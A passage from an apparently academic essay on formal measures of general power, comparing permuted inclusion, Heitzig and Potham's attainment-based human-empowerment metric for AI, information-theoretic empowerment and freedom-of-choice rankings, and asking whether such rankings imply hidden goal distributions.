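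Proposition 3 shows that the random agent is at least as likely to choose the position that ranks higher under permuted inclusion as the one that ranks lower. Tarsney's counterexample shows that it need not be more likely to do so. One position offers a single lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's, so the second position ranks higher. But an agent chooses the first position if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and the second if it prefers outcome 2, and these preferences are equally likely by symmetry. Under a fourth relation, which combines relabelling with interiority, the agent is strictly more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.

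Permuted inclusion satisfies monotonicity and Kreps's second axiom, but it violates independence. The menus {1} and {2} tie because each is a relabelling of the other. Mixing {1} evenly with {1} gives outcome 1 for sure, while mixing {2} evenly with {1} gives an even chance of 1 or 2. Neither mixture is a relabelling of the other, so permuted inclusion leaves them unranked, although independence requires them to tie.

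Under a symmetric distribution, the expected utility of the best choice is the same for all single-outcome menus, because every outcome has the same average utility. This measure also ranks A at least as high as B whenever permuted inclusion does, since relabelling a menu's outcomes doesn't change its expected best utility. Permuted inclusion is therefore part of the ranking that places A at least as high as B when every symmetric distribution gives A at least as high an expected best utility.

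### Why no complete ranking suits every symmetric distribution

Tarsney then proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking can do the same. The proof compares two positions, which are simplest to describe with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can veto one outcome and get an even chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

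| Agent's utilities | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the other two worth 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One outcome worth 1, the other two worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the veto, and one that is hard to please chooses the boost. Some symmetric and regular distributions make nearly all agents easy to please, while others make nearly all hard to please. A complete ranking that puts either choice above the other therefore makes the wrong prediction for some of these distributions. A tie also fails, because it would require the two choices to be equally likely under every distribution.

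One kind of agent has the goal "get one of these two", and the other has the goal "get this one". The count ranking puts almost no limit on how weight is divided between those goals, and symmetry doesn't limit it either.

Complete measures exist, but each must rank the veto against the boost, even though agents with different goals choose differently. If the utilities are independent and uniform, the highest, middle and lowest of the three average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The veto is then worth 0.625 on average and the boost 0.6, and two agents in three choose the veto. Tarsney considers another complete measure, which takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes and averages over all the sets. This equals the expected value of the best choice when a coin toss decides whether the agent welcomes each outcome, since every set of outcomes is then equally likely to be the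 welcome one. It gives the veto 0.6875 and the boost 0.65. The measure satisfies all the axioms, but it doesn't predict what hard-to-please agents will choose.

Even when we know the distribution of goals, we can compare the positions either by how many agents would choose each or by how much each is worth on average. Suppose 40 percent of agents are easy to please and 60 percent are hard to please. Most will choose the boost, but the veto is worth 0.7 on average and the boost 0.68, because the easily pleased agents gain more from the veto than the others lose. Turner and colleagues describe a similar gap in their framework, where seeking power can be a detour for most reward functions even though it has the higher average value. Tarsney's theorem is about predicting choices, so someone who accepts a particular goal distribution can still rank all positions by average success.

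Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles, without information about where agents' goals come from, must either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict choices. The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. A position from which it could bring about any outcome for certain offers every possible lottery, so no agent would prefer another position.

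### Adding up goals without giving them probabilities

The next measure was designed to guide an AI system rather than to predict one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to keep people powerful, without trying to learn what each person wants. For each goal on a list, the system estimates C, the probability that the person would attain the goal if they were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. A goal here is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching one of them. The person's power, in bits, is

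I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …), with one term for each goal,

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can choose between k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits, so on sure outcomes this is the count ranking again.

In a small grid simulation, a person stood behind a locked door, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about which cell the person wanted to reach.

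The formula at first rested partly on convenience. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive it from seven axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the attainment probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. |
| Responsiveness | Power changes continuously with each probability and rises when any of them rises. |
| Separability | A goal that is equally attainable in two positions has no effect on which position is better. |
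| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing. |
| Reliability | Moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. |
| Delay | Multiplying every attainment probability by the same factor does not change which position is better. |
| Additivity | If two worlds don't interact and each goal combines one from each world, the person's powers in the two worlds add up. |

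The first four axioms make power an increasing function of a sum, f(C₁) + f(C₂) + …, with the same f for every goal. Reliability makes f strictly convex, so each further gain in probability counts for more than the last. The delay axiom limits f to a positive power, a negative power or a logarithm. The last two are undefined for a goal with probability zero, so f must be a positive power, and convexity requires the exponent to be above 1. Additivity then requires the function applied to the sum to be a logarithm.

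Heitzig and Potham's measure violates the independence axiom about mixing menus, which is different from the separability axiom they call "independence". Suppose the exponent is 2, the person is fully rational, delay doesn't matter, and the two goals are to get outcome 1 and to get outcome 2. A position that leads to outcome 1 for certain has a sum of 1, as does one that leads to outcome 2 for certain. If each is mixed half-and-half with a sure outcome 1, the first sum stays at 1, but the second falls to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

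| Position after mixing | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure outcome 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even chance of outcome 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The original positions tie, so independence requires the mixtures to tie too. They would tie if the exponent were 1, because both sums would equal 1. The reliability axiom therefore causes independence to fail.

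The case for that axiom is that a choice between two sure outcomes seems to give more power than a choice between two coin tosses, each over a different pair of outcomes. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 2 for the sure outcomes and 1 for the coin tosses. But the axiom also affects people who have no choice. If outcome 1 will happen whatever the person does, the sum is 1. If one of k outcomes will happen at random, it is 1/k. Yet if each of the k outcomes is equally likely to be the one the person wants, the chance of getting it is 1/k in both cases. The measure is therefore higher when the outcome is predictable, even if the person has no more influence over it. Heitzig and Potham regard the random case as one in which nature has all the power, and they favour an exponent of 2 because the scale then runs symmetrically from −log₂ k to log₂ k.

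Monotonicity depends on how well people choose. Suppose a person is five times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. The sum of squares is 1 with one option and 1.56 with four, but only 0.87 with 20, because the person makes so many mistakes. The robot would offer about four options. This doesn't conflict with monotonicity if each menu lists what the person can really bring about, because with 20 options the person can no longer be certain of getting the first one.

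### Does this measure contain a prior over goals?

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states that the measure includes no prior over the person's goals. The robot knows the list of goals but has no belief about which one the person holds.

The theorems on menus of lotteries support part of this claim. For a fully rational person, C is the best available probability of attaining a given goal, and the measure rises whenever this probability rises for any goal on the list. The measure therefore has an ordinal representation, and the uniqueness theorem implies that only the goals on the list fit the ranking, apart from any that nothing could affect. But the ranking violates independence, so it has no goal distribution in the sense of Dekel and colleagues, meaning a distribution over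 expected-utility goals that reproduces the ranking as the expected value of the best choice.

The same paper also gives the measure a Bayesian reading. Suppose each of the N goals is equally likely, and a person with a given goal "succeeds" with probability C^ζ. Then

I = log₂ N + log₂ (the overall probability of success).

For example, someone who can attain two of four goals for certain has an overall success probability of 1/2 and 2 − 1 = 1 bit of power. When the exponent is 2, success could mean attaining the goal in both of two independent attempts.

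A uniform distribution therefore fits the ranking if a goal's utility can be the square of a probability. The square ranks lotteries in the same order as the probability itself, but it isn't an expected-utility function. Heitzig and Potham compare their formula to theories of choice in which people distort probabilities in this way.

So the robot needs no belief about anyone's goals, but its scores are the same as if it thought every goal on the list equally likely. Heitzig and Potham use this equivalence in their learning method, which replaces the sum with an average over goals that the robot can estimate by sampling. The later paper suggests using a changing prior instead of the plain sum, which would let the robot gradually learn what a person wants.

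The weights also depend on how finely the list divides up the goals. Suppose one person can sail east or west and another can only enter parliament. If the list contains "go to sea" and "enter parliament", both people have a sum of 1. If "sail east" and "sail west" are separate goals, the sailor has a sum of 2. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every state of the world model a goal. The designer then doesn't have to choose how to divide up the goals, but still has to decide how detailed the world model should be, and a room divided into more cells would count for more.

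### Empowerment and noisy actions

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of an agent's influence, defined without reference to goals. It treats the agent's actions as signals sent through a channel and the resulting states as what is received. If the agent picks its actions at random with given probabilities, the *mutual information* between actions and states is the average number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the state. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, which is the highest mutual information the agent can achieve by adjusting those probabilities.

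If the result of every action is certain, the observer can identify only the result. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different results, so it ranks menus by that number, as the count ranking does. This ranking fits goals such as those set by independent coin tosses.

Those goals may have nothing to do with what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways a robot could set up a person's surroundings for three steps. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches or wait, but can't enter any of the four rooms they might want to reach. There are 8³ = 512 possible histories, so empowerment is 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work but the person can enter any room at any step, which allows 13 histories and 3.7 bits. Empowerment is higher in the first setting, although the switches don't help the person reach any of the four rooms. It ranks the settings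 as if each pattern of switches were as likely to be wanted as each way of entering a room.

When actions have uncertain results, even Kreps's second axiom fails. Suppose the following actions are possible.

| Action | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With only a₁ and a₂, the outcome always reveals the action. The agent does best by choosing them equally often, and empowerment is 1 bit.

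To see whether b would help, we compare its results with the outcomes that the agent's best random choice already produces, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For each outcome of b, take the logarithm of its probability under b divided by its existing probability, and then average these numbers using b's probabilities:

1/3 × log₂ (1/3 ÷ 1/2) + 2/3 × log₂ (2/3 ÷ 1/4) = 0.748.

An extra action raises the capacity exactly when this average exceeds the agent's current capacity. Here the average is 0.748 and the current capacity is 1, so adding b does not raise it.

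Adding c to the original two actions raises empowerment to log₂ 2.25 = 1.170 bits. The best random choice of action now produces the three outcomes with probabilities 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. Outcome 2 has become rare, which makes b more distinctive. The same average for b is now 1.585, which exceeds 1.170, so adding b raises empowerment further, to 1.254 bits. The agent achieves this without using a₂.

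An addition that does not improve the smaller menu therefore improves the larger one. By Kreps's theorem, no set of goals combined with a strictly increasing aggregator can reproduce this ranking, even if the goals violate expected utility. Monotonicity and independence together imply Kreps's second axiom. Empowerment is monotonic but violates that axiom, so it also violates independence.

The fort ranking violated the same axiom for a good reason, but the violation is harder to defend here. Someone who wants outcome 2 has a 1/2 chance of getting it with a₂ and a 2/3 chance with b. Adding b to the first two actions therefore helps with a possible goal and hurts with none, but empowerment stays at 1 bit. That result is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much an agent can signal through its actions, but not if power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

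### Bounds between attainment and empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected the last two measures through a quantity they call *goal revelation*. This is the average number of bits that an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is the information that passes from the person's actions to events when the person acts as they normally would. The floor depends only on the attainment measure. If M is the sum inside its logarithm, and M is at least 1, then for N goals

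floor = (M/N) × log₂ M + (1 − M/N) × log₂ ((N − M)/(N − 1)).

The lower bound assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. To derive it, suppose the observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This guess is right with probability at least M/N, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that probability into a minimum number of bits. The upper bounds hold because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and because empowerment is already a maximum over all possible ways of acting.

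Heitzig and Potham prove a bound in the other direction for one-step worlds. Empowerment is never higher than the attainment measure if each outcome is a goal, the person is fully rational, and the exponent is 1. We can calculate both bounds for the noisy actions above.

| Available actions | Floor | Empowerment | Attainment measure, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁, a₂, b | 0.455 | 1 | 1.115 |
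| a₁, a₂, c | 0.768 | 1.170 | 1.322 |
| a₁, a₂, b, c | 0.971 | 1.254 | 1.415 |

Adding b to the first two actions raises the attainment measure and the floor, but not empowerment. So the bounds limit how far apart the measures can be, but a change can still affect some of them and not others.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction. People who can reliably attain their goals must have some empowerment, but in the switches example a person has high empowerment and can attain none of the listed goals. Goal revelation has a similar weakness. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and attains it 90 percent of the time, and failures reveal nothing about which goal it was. An observer learns 0.9 bits on average, which is above the floor of 0.531. If someone rewires the controls so that the actions for each goal produce the result of the other, the observer still learns 0.9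 bits, but the person never attains their goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the measures agree in random one-step worlds with eight actions and five outcomes. They made 1,000 comparisons of 50 positions each. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best position in 57.8 percent of them, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 percent. These conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome counted as a goal and nobody had rewired the controls.

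## Whether the goals belong to the idea of power or only to its description

Heitzig and Potham derived their measure from axioms that don't mention how likely any goal is, but a robot that uses it scores positions as if every goal on its list were equally likely. We could treat those equal probabilities as a hidden part of the measure or as just another way of writing it. The same question arises for every ranking of positions that the theorems cover.

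### The argument in premises

The case for hidden goals has four premises.

1. A notion of general power ranks every pair of positions, allowing ties.
2. The ranking satisfies the axioms of Kreps's theorem or of the theorem on menus of lotteries.
3. For every ranking that satisfies those axioms, some expected best choice, with positive weights on goals, reproduces it.
4. If an expected best choice reproduces a ranking, the notion of power behind the ranking contains a goal distribution.

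Therefore every notion of general power contains a goal distribution.

Premise 3 is a theorem, but someone can reject premise 1 by leaving some positions unranked, as containment does, or premise 2 by ranking positions as the commander of the fort with three gates does. Premise 4 needs a convention for turning weights into probabilities. Even if we grant that convention and the other premises, premise 4 depends on inferring "the notion contains a distribution" from "a distribution reproduces the ranking", and this inference fails in other subjects.

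Suppose a surveyor ranks landowners by the total area of their fields. If each field is an item and each holding is a menu, the ranking is complete and satisfies both of Kreps's axioms, because adding a field always adds area. An expected best choice gives the same ranking if there is one goal for each field ("get this field"), weighted by the field's area. The surveyor therefore ranks landowners as if treasure were buried at a random spot and each were judged by the chance of owning that spot, but this doesn't make treasure part of the idea of area.

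Premise 4 also proves too much. The count ranking fits both an average over coin tosses and a worst-case rule whose goals have no probabilities. If fitting a formula were enough to make its parts belong to the idea of counting, that idea would both include and exclude a probability distribution over goals.

A defender can fairly reply that power, unlike area, is by definition the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. But this definition doesn't give the goals weights. To show that the weights are also part of the idea of power, the defender needs evidence that they justify the ranking or explain why someone holds it.

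### Counting options without mentioning preferences

Economists have argued about justification in their work on freedom of choice. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, who might become a civil engineer either because it is her favourite of many occupations open to her or because it is the only one. The standard methods of welfare economics treat the two cases as equally good. Many economists think Jill has something more in the first case and have tried to measure it.

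Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer.

- All menus with a single item tie, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing an item from both, doesn't change how they compare.

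None of the axioms refers to what anyone wants, but together they imply the count ranking. The first step of the proof is to show that menus of the same size tie. {chicken} ties with {fish}, so {steak, chicken} ties with {steak, fish}. Swapping one item at a time like this can turn any menu into any other of the same size, and each swap leaves a tie.

Next, adding an item always improves a menu. {steak, chicken} beats {steak}, so adding soup to both makes {steak, soup, chicken} beat {steak, soup}, and the same method works for longer menus. Now suppose A has more items than B. Then A contains a smaller menu with as many items as B. That menu ties with B, and A beats it, so A beats B. These axioms therefore imply completeness, which is premise 1 of the argument about power, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

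Foster weakens the axioms to find out which one matters most. If adding a second item only has to make a menu no worse, a ranking in which all menus tie also becomes possible. If, in addition, the third axiom covers adding items but not removing them, a ranking may also count items up to some number k and ignore the rest. All these rankings treat the items alike, and Foster concludes that the axiom about single items is the key one.

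We can find goals that fit each of Foster's rankings. Suppose that k − 1 outcomes, chosen at random, turn out to be unacceptable and that the agent is happy with any of the others. A menu of k or more items is then certain to include an acceptable one, and each item added to a shorter menu raises the chance. With four possible outcomes, the chances are as follows.

| The person counts up to | Unacceptable outcomes | One item | Two items | Three items | Four items |
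|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If someone decides that two options are as good as ten, they move from the first row to the third. The agent in the description then changes from wanting one particular outcome to accepting all but one. But the person may have changed their mind only about how much choice is worth having, without thinking about what agents want.

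### Valuing freedom through possible preferences

Counting gives a sailor's option of drowning the same weight as the option of becoming captain. The third axiom also ignores how similar the options are. If {sail east} ties with {enter parliament}, then adding "sail west" to both must leave a tie, although {enter parliament, sail west} seems to offer more choice than {sail east, sail west}. Foster calls the count ranking profoundly arbitrary.

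Nehring and Puppe object to the axiom that every addition helps, because it rules out settled preferences. If a sailor would never choose to drown over staying ashore, whatever else they came to want, then adding "drown" to {stay ashore} does not help. Preferences do not appear in the axiom, but it excludes any ranking on which one item is at least as good as another under every goal.

The alternative is to value options by the preferences someone might have. Jones and Sugden took this approach in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves later ranked menus using the preferences a reasonable person might have. In 1995 Kenneth Arrow went further by assigning explicit probabilities to the possible preferences and measuring freedom as the expected value of the best choice. Foster notes that Arrow's measure can also produce the count ranking if every ordering of the items is possible and equally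 likely. The count ranking can therefore be justified either without mentioning preferences or by averaging over all of them.

A rule can also use goals without weighting them. Foster describes one that counts every item a menu makes superfluous, including the items on the menu itself. An item is superfluous if, under each possible preference, the menu has something at least as good. For the diner who will want either steak or chicken, with fish second in both cases, {steak, chicken} scores 3 because it makes fish superfluous. {steak, fish} scores 2 and {steak} scores 1. With only one possible preference, the rule ranks menus by their best item. If every preference is possible, only the items on a menu are superfluous, and the rule becomes the count ranking. The rule satisfies Kreps's axioms, so some weights would produce the same ranking, but a person can follow it with only a list of possible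 goals, without judging how likely each one is.

Nehring and Puppe also question whether the goals in Kreps's theorem need to be likely. A preference with zero probability may still be relevant because it is reasonable or because a person could choose to adopt it. Several preferences may also hold at once, as different points of view. For instance, someone may enjoy imagining many lives while knowing that they will live only one. Weights on these points of view would measure their importance rather than their probability.

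A ranking of menus can sometimes rule out one of these readings. If two preferences are reasonable, a compromise that averages their utilities seems reasonable too, but the tastes someone is likely to have later need not include that compromise. The diner in the earlier example will want either steak or chicken, and finds a mixed grill as good as whichever one they want. Averaging the two appetites equally gives the grill a value of 1 and the other dishes 0.5, so if that compromise counted, adding the grill would improve {steak, chicken}. This diner gains nothing from adding it, so their ranking doesn't fit the reading based on reasonable preferences.

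Nehring and Puppe prove exactly when a set of goals that includes all such compromises can fit. If losing either of two items alone would leave a person no worse off, losing both must also leave them no worse off, unless they regard the two as equal under every goal. The diner fails this test because, with all three dishes on the menu, they can do without the steak or without the grill, but not without both. The count ranking passes because losing any item leaves the person worse off, so it fits both readings.

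### No goals or evenly balanced goals

Two people might treat all outcomes alike, one because she thinks the possible goals balance out, and the other because she has no view about goals and only counts what agents can do. They would give the same ranking but respond differently to news. Suppose both rank {sea, parliament} level with {sea, monastery}, and then learn that no agent will ever want to enter a monastery. The person who thought the goals balanced out should now rank {sea, parliament} higher. The person who was counting what agents can do has no reason to change her ranking, since agents can still enter a monastery. It is reasonable to say that only the person who should change her ranking had a distribution over goals in mind.

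Someone who measures power by counting outcomes faces a harder question, which is Heitzig and Potham's problem of how finely to divide them. The natural reason to treat "sail east" and "sail west" as one outcome is that hardly anyone cares about the direction, which is a judgment about people's goals.

The person counting outcomes could avoid relying on an opinion about which ones are different by separating them wherever they differ physically, such as by location. The ranking would then not depend on goals, but an agent that could reach a thousand spots in an empty field would rank as more powerful than one that could reach every office in the government. Few people would accept that as a measure of the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. So the suspicion of hidden goals is a stronger objection to the list of outcomes than to counting them.

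### What as-if probabilities describe

Philosophers have had a similar argument about theorems like Savage's, which represent choices by probabilities and utilities. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that such a theorem by itself gives no reason to think that people have those probabilities in mind. We can likewise represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, even though it isn't one.

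They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences between actions stay the same. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain action would do so, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, so it assigns him the same ones as before, even though they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

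To draw conclusions about a mind, we must also assume that if a person's preferences have a representation of this kind, its probabilities and utilities are the person's own. Meacham and Weisberg call this assumption Representation Accuracy and argue that it is either unjustified or uninteresting. As an empirical claim it lacks support, because real people regularly violate the axioms, so we have no evidence about what goes on in the minds of people who obey them. As a definition of "degree of belief" it is automatically true, but then we need a reason to think that the defined quantity is what people ordinarily mean by belief. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in these theorems that makes the constructed probabilities match a person's degrees of belief.

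Premise 4 makes the same assumption about goals, and it can be read in the same two ways. It is either a claim about people who rank positions, which needs evidence from outside the ranking, or a definition, which makes "contains a goal distribution" mean only "satisfies the axioms". Claiming instead that people should rank positions as if they had a distribution doesn't help. Meacham and Weisberg say the corresponding move for beliefs "gives up the game", because it adds nothing to the claim that people should obey the axioms.

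In 2000 Lyle Zynda gave another reason for caution. Whenever probabilities fit a person's choices, so do numbers that aren't probabilities, if we also change how they combine with utilities. Zynda's example multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, so the diner's 0.9 for steak becomes 9.1 and the 0.1 for chicken becomes 1.9. The new rule subtracts 1 from each goal's number, multiplies it by the best result under that goal, and adds the products. This makes {steak} worth 8.1, {chicken} 0.9 and {steak, chicken} 9, nine times their old values, so the ranking is unchanged.

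Zynda suggested that only what all such representations share is real, which seems to leave only how a person ranks possibilities by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is too little, because we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing is much more likely than another, and such differences help explain how people deliberate and choose.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to keep the differences. It compares beliefs with lengths. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could record 10 to the power of each length and multiply instead. The numbers and the rule for combining them would change together, while the rods stayed the same. On this view, 0.9 and 9.1 can represent the same state of belief in two formats. Two representations are equivalent if a one-to-one rewriting of each ingredient turns one into the other and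 preserves how the ingredients together determine preferences.

By this standard, moving weight from probabilities into utilities that vary with the state is a real change, not just a new format. The two diners rank every menu alike, but one assigns chances of 0.9 and 0.1 and has equal stakes, while the other assigns even chances and has unequal stakes. A one-to-one rewriting cannot turn both 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5, so the diners have different beliefs.

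Even a firm realist about probability should therefore deny that a ranking of positions reveals a distribution over goals. The ranking would reveal one under Savage's assumption that a prize is equally good in every state, but that assumption fails when the states are goals, because goals differ in how good they make each outcome.

### What realists and instrumentalists can still claim

Realists hold that people's beliefs and desires exist independently of their preferences and help to cause them. These can be the best explanation of a particular ranking. Suppose someone ranks all 1,023 menus that can be formed from ten outcomes, and two weighted goals reproduce the whole ranking. If they hear that one of the goals has become rarer and revise the ranking just as a lower weight would predict, it would be strange to insist that the goals were only a convenient summary of the ranking.

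But the same reasoning can count against hidden goals. If someone ranks the 1,023 menus by length, any set of goals that fits the ranking must contain at least ten goals, one for each possible favourite. "More options are better" is a simpler explanation, and it also predicts that the person will ignore news about what agents want. The realist's case therefore depends on the person and can't establish a conclusion about every notion of power.

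An instrumentalist doesn't ask whether the goals are real. Dekel and Lipman, who helped prove the 2001 theorem, argue that the purpose of economic theory is to provide predictions and understanding, and they judge representation theorems by what the theorems contribute to that purpose. Kreps's descriptive reading of the goals in his own theorem is similar.

This attitude especially suits a measure of power, because a formula has no state of mind that we could misdescribe. If a robot will act on the formula, its designer should know whether the robot will treat patterns of light switches as though people wanted them as much as they want to enter rooms. The fitted goals show that it will, and the designer can then change the formula, whether or not anyone had those goals in mind. The complaint that "as if" concedes the goals may not be real matters less here, since the designer wanted a prediction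 rather than a theory of belief.

However, the instrumentalist can't accuse anyone of having a hidden opinion, because that accusation needs the realist's evidence. A critic can still ask an author to defend a ranking that favours sailors over politicians.

### Power as a fact about abilities

The theorems are about preferences, but "this agent has more power than that one" may state a plain fact about what the agents can do. The mathematics would still apply, since it covers any ranking that satisfies the axioms, including the surveyor's ranking. But the usual reasons for accepting the axioms concern people who make choices.

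Completeness is plausible for a preference partly because a person offered two menus has to take one. Comparisons of ability don't require such a choice, and there may be no answer to whether a chess grandmaster is more skilled than a concert violinist. The defence of Kreps's second axiom relies on what a person expects to want, and the defence of independence relies on how they would choose between gambles. If power is a fact rather than a preference, there may be no chooser with such expectations or attitudes to gambles.

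Monotonicity is still easy to justify after this change, but the other axioms need new arguments. Arguing for premise 2 by taking the fact in question to be an agent's chance of success assumes the conclusion. That chance is a number, which would make the ranking complete, but it depends on what the agent is trying to do, so an overall chance requires a distribution over goals from the start.

### Opponents and the cost of acting

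The theorems also treat a position as a menu from which the agent picks freely. Bervoets describes this as the standard approach in the literature on freedom of choice. It fits a diner ordering a meal better than a politician, who gets results that also depend on what rivals do.

Suppose a candidate can run for mayor or for judge, and a rival can block either campaign but not both. The candidate will win whichever office the rival leaves open. If the rival blocks one at random, the candidate has an even chance of each office. If the rival is friendly and leaves open the one the candidate wants, the position is as good as the menu {mayor, judge}. If the rival is hostile and knows what the candidate wants, the candidate always gets the less preferred office.

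| Rival | Chance of becoming mayor when that is the goal | Chance of becoming judge when that is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hostile | 0 | 0 |

No menu of lotteries over the two offices can produce the last row. The chances in any such lottery add up to 1, so if a person can choose freely from a menu, their best chances of getting each office add up to at least 1. In the last row, how others respond depends on the agent's goal, so the list of what the agent can bring about changes with the goal. The position is clear, but the theorems don't cover it because there is no single list to rank.

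A different problem is that a menu can leave out what a person gives up to get an item. One person may be able to enter parliament by filling in a form, and another only by giving up ten years and all their savings. If the items are just "parliament" and "home", the two have the same menu. We can fix this by making these losses part of the outcome, so that "parliament with savings" and "parliament without savings" are different items. The theorems then apply, but anyone ranking the two positions has to judge how much savings matter compared with a seat, and the answer will vary from one goal to another.

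The effort of deciding is harder to include because it depends on the whole menu, and Nehring and Puppe explicitly set it aside. Suppose the diner loses 0.02 for each dish they have to consider. The value of {steak} falls from 0.9 to 0.88, that of {steak, chicken} from 1 to 0.96, and that of {steak, chicken, fish} from 1 to 0.94. Adding fish now lowers the menu's value, which violates monotonicity. A defender of the axiom can say that the longer menu gives the diner just as much power but is more tiring to use. That is plausible for three dishes, but less so for an agent with so many options that it could never find the ones it needs.
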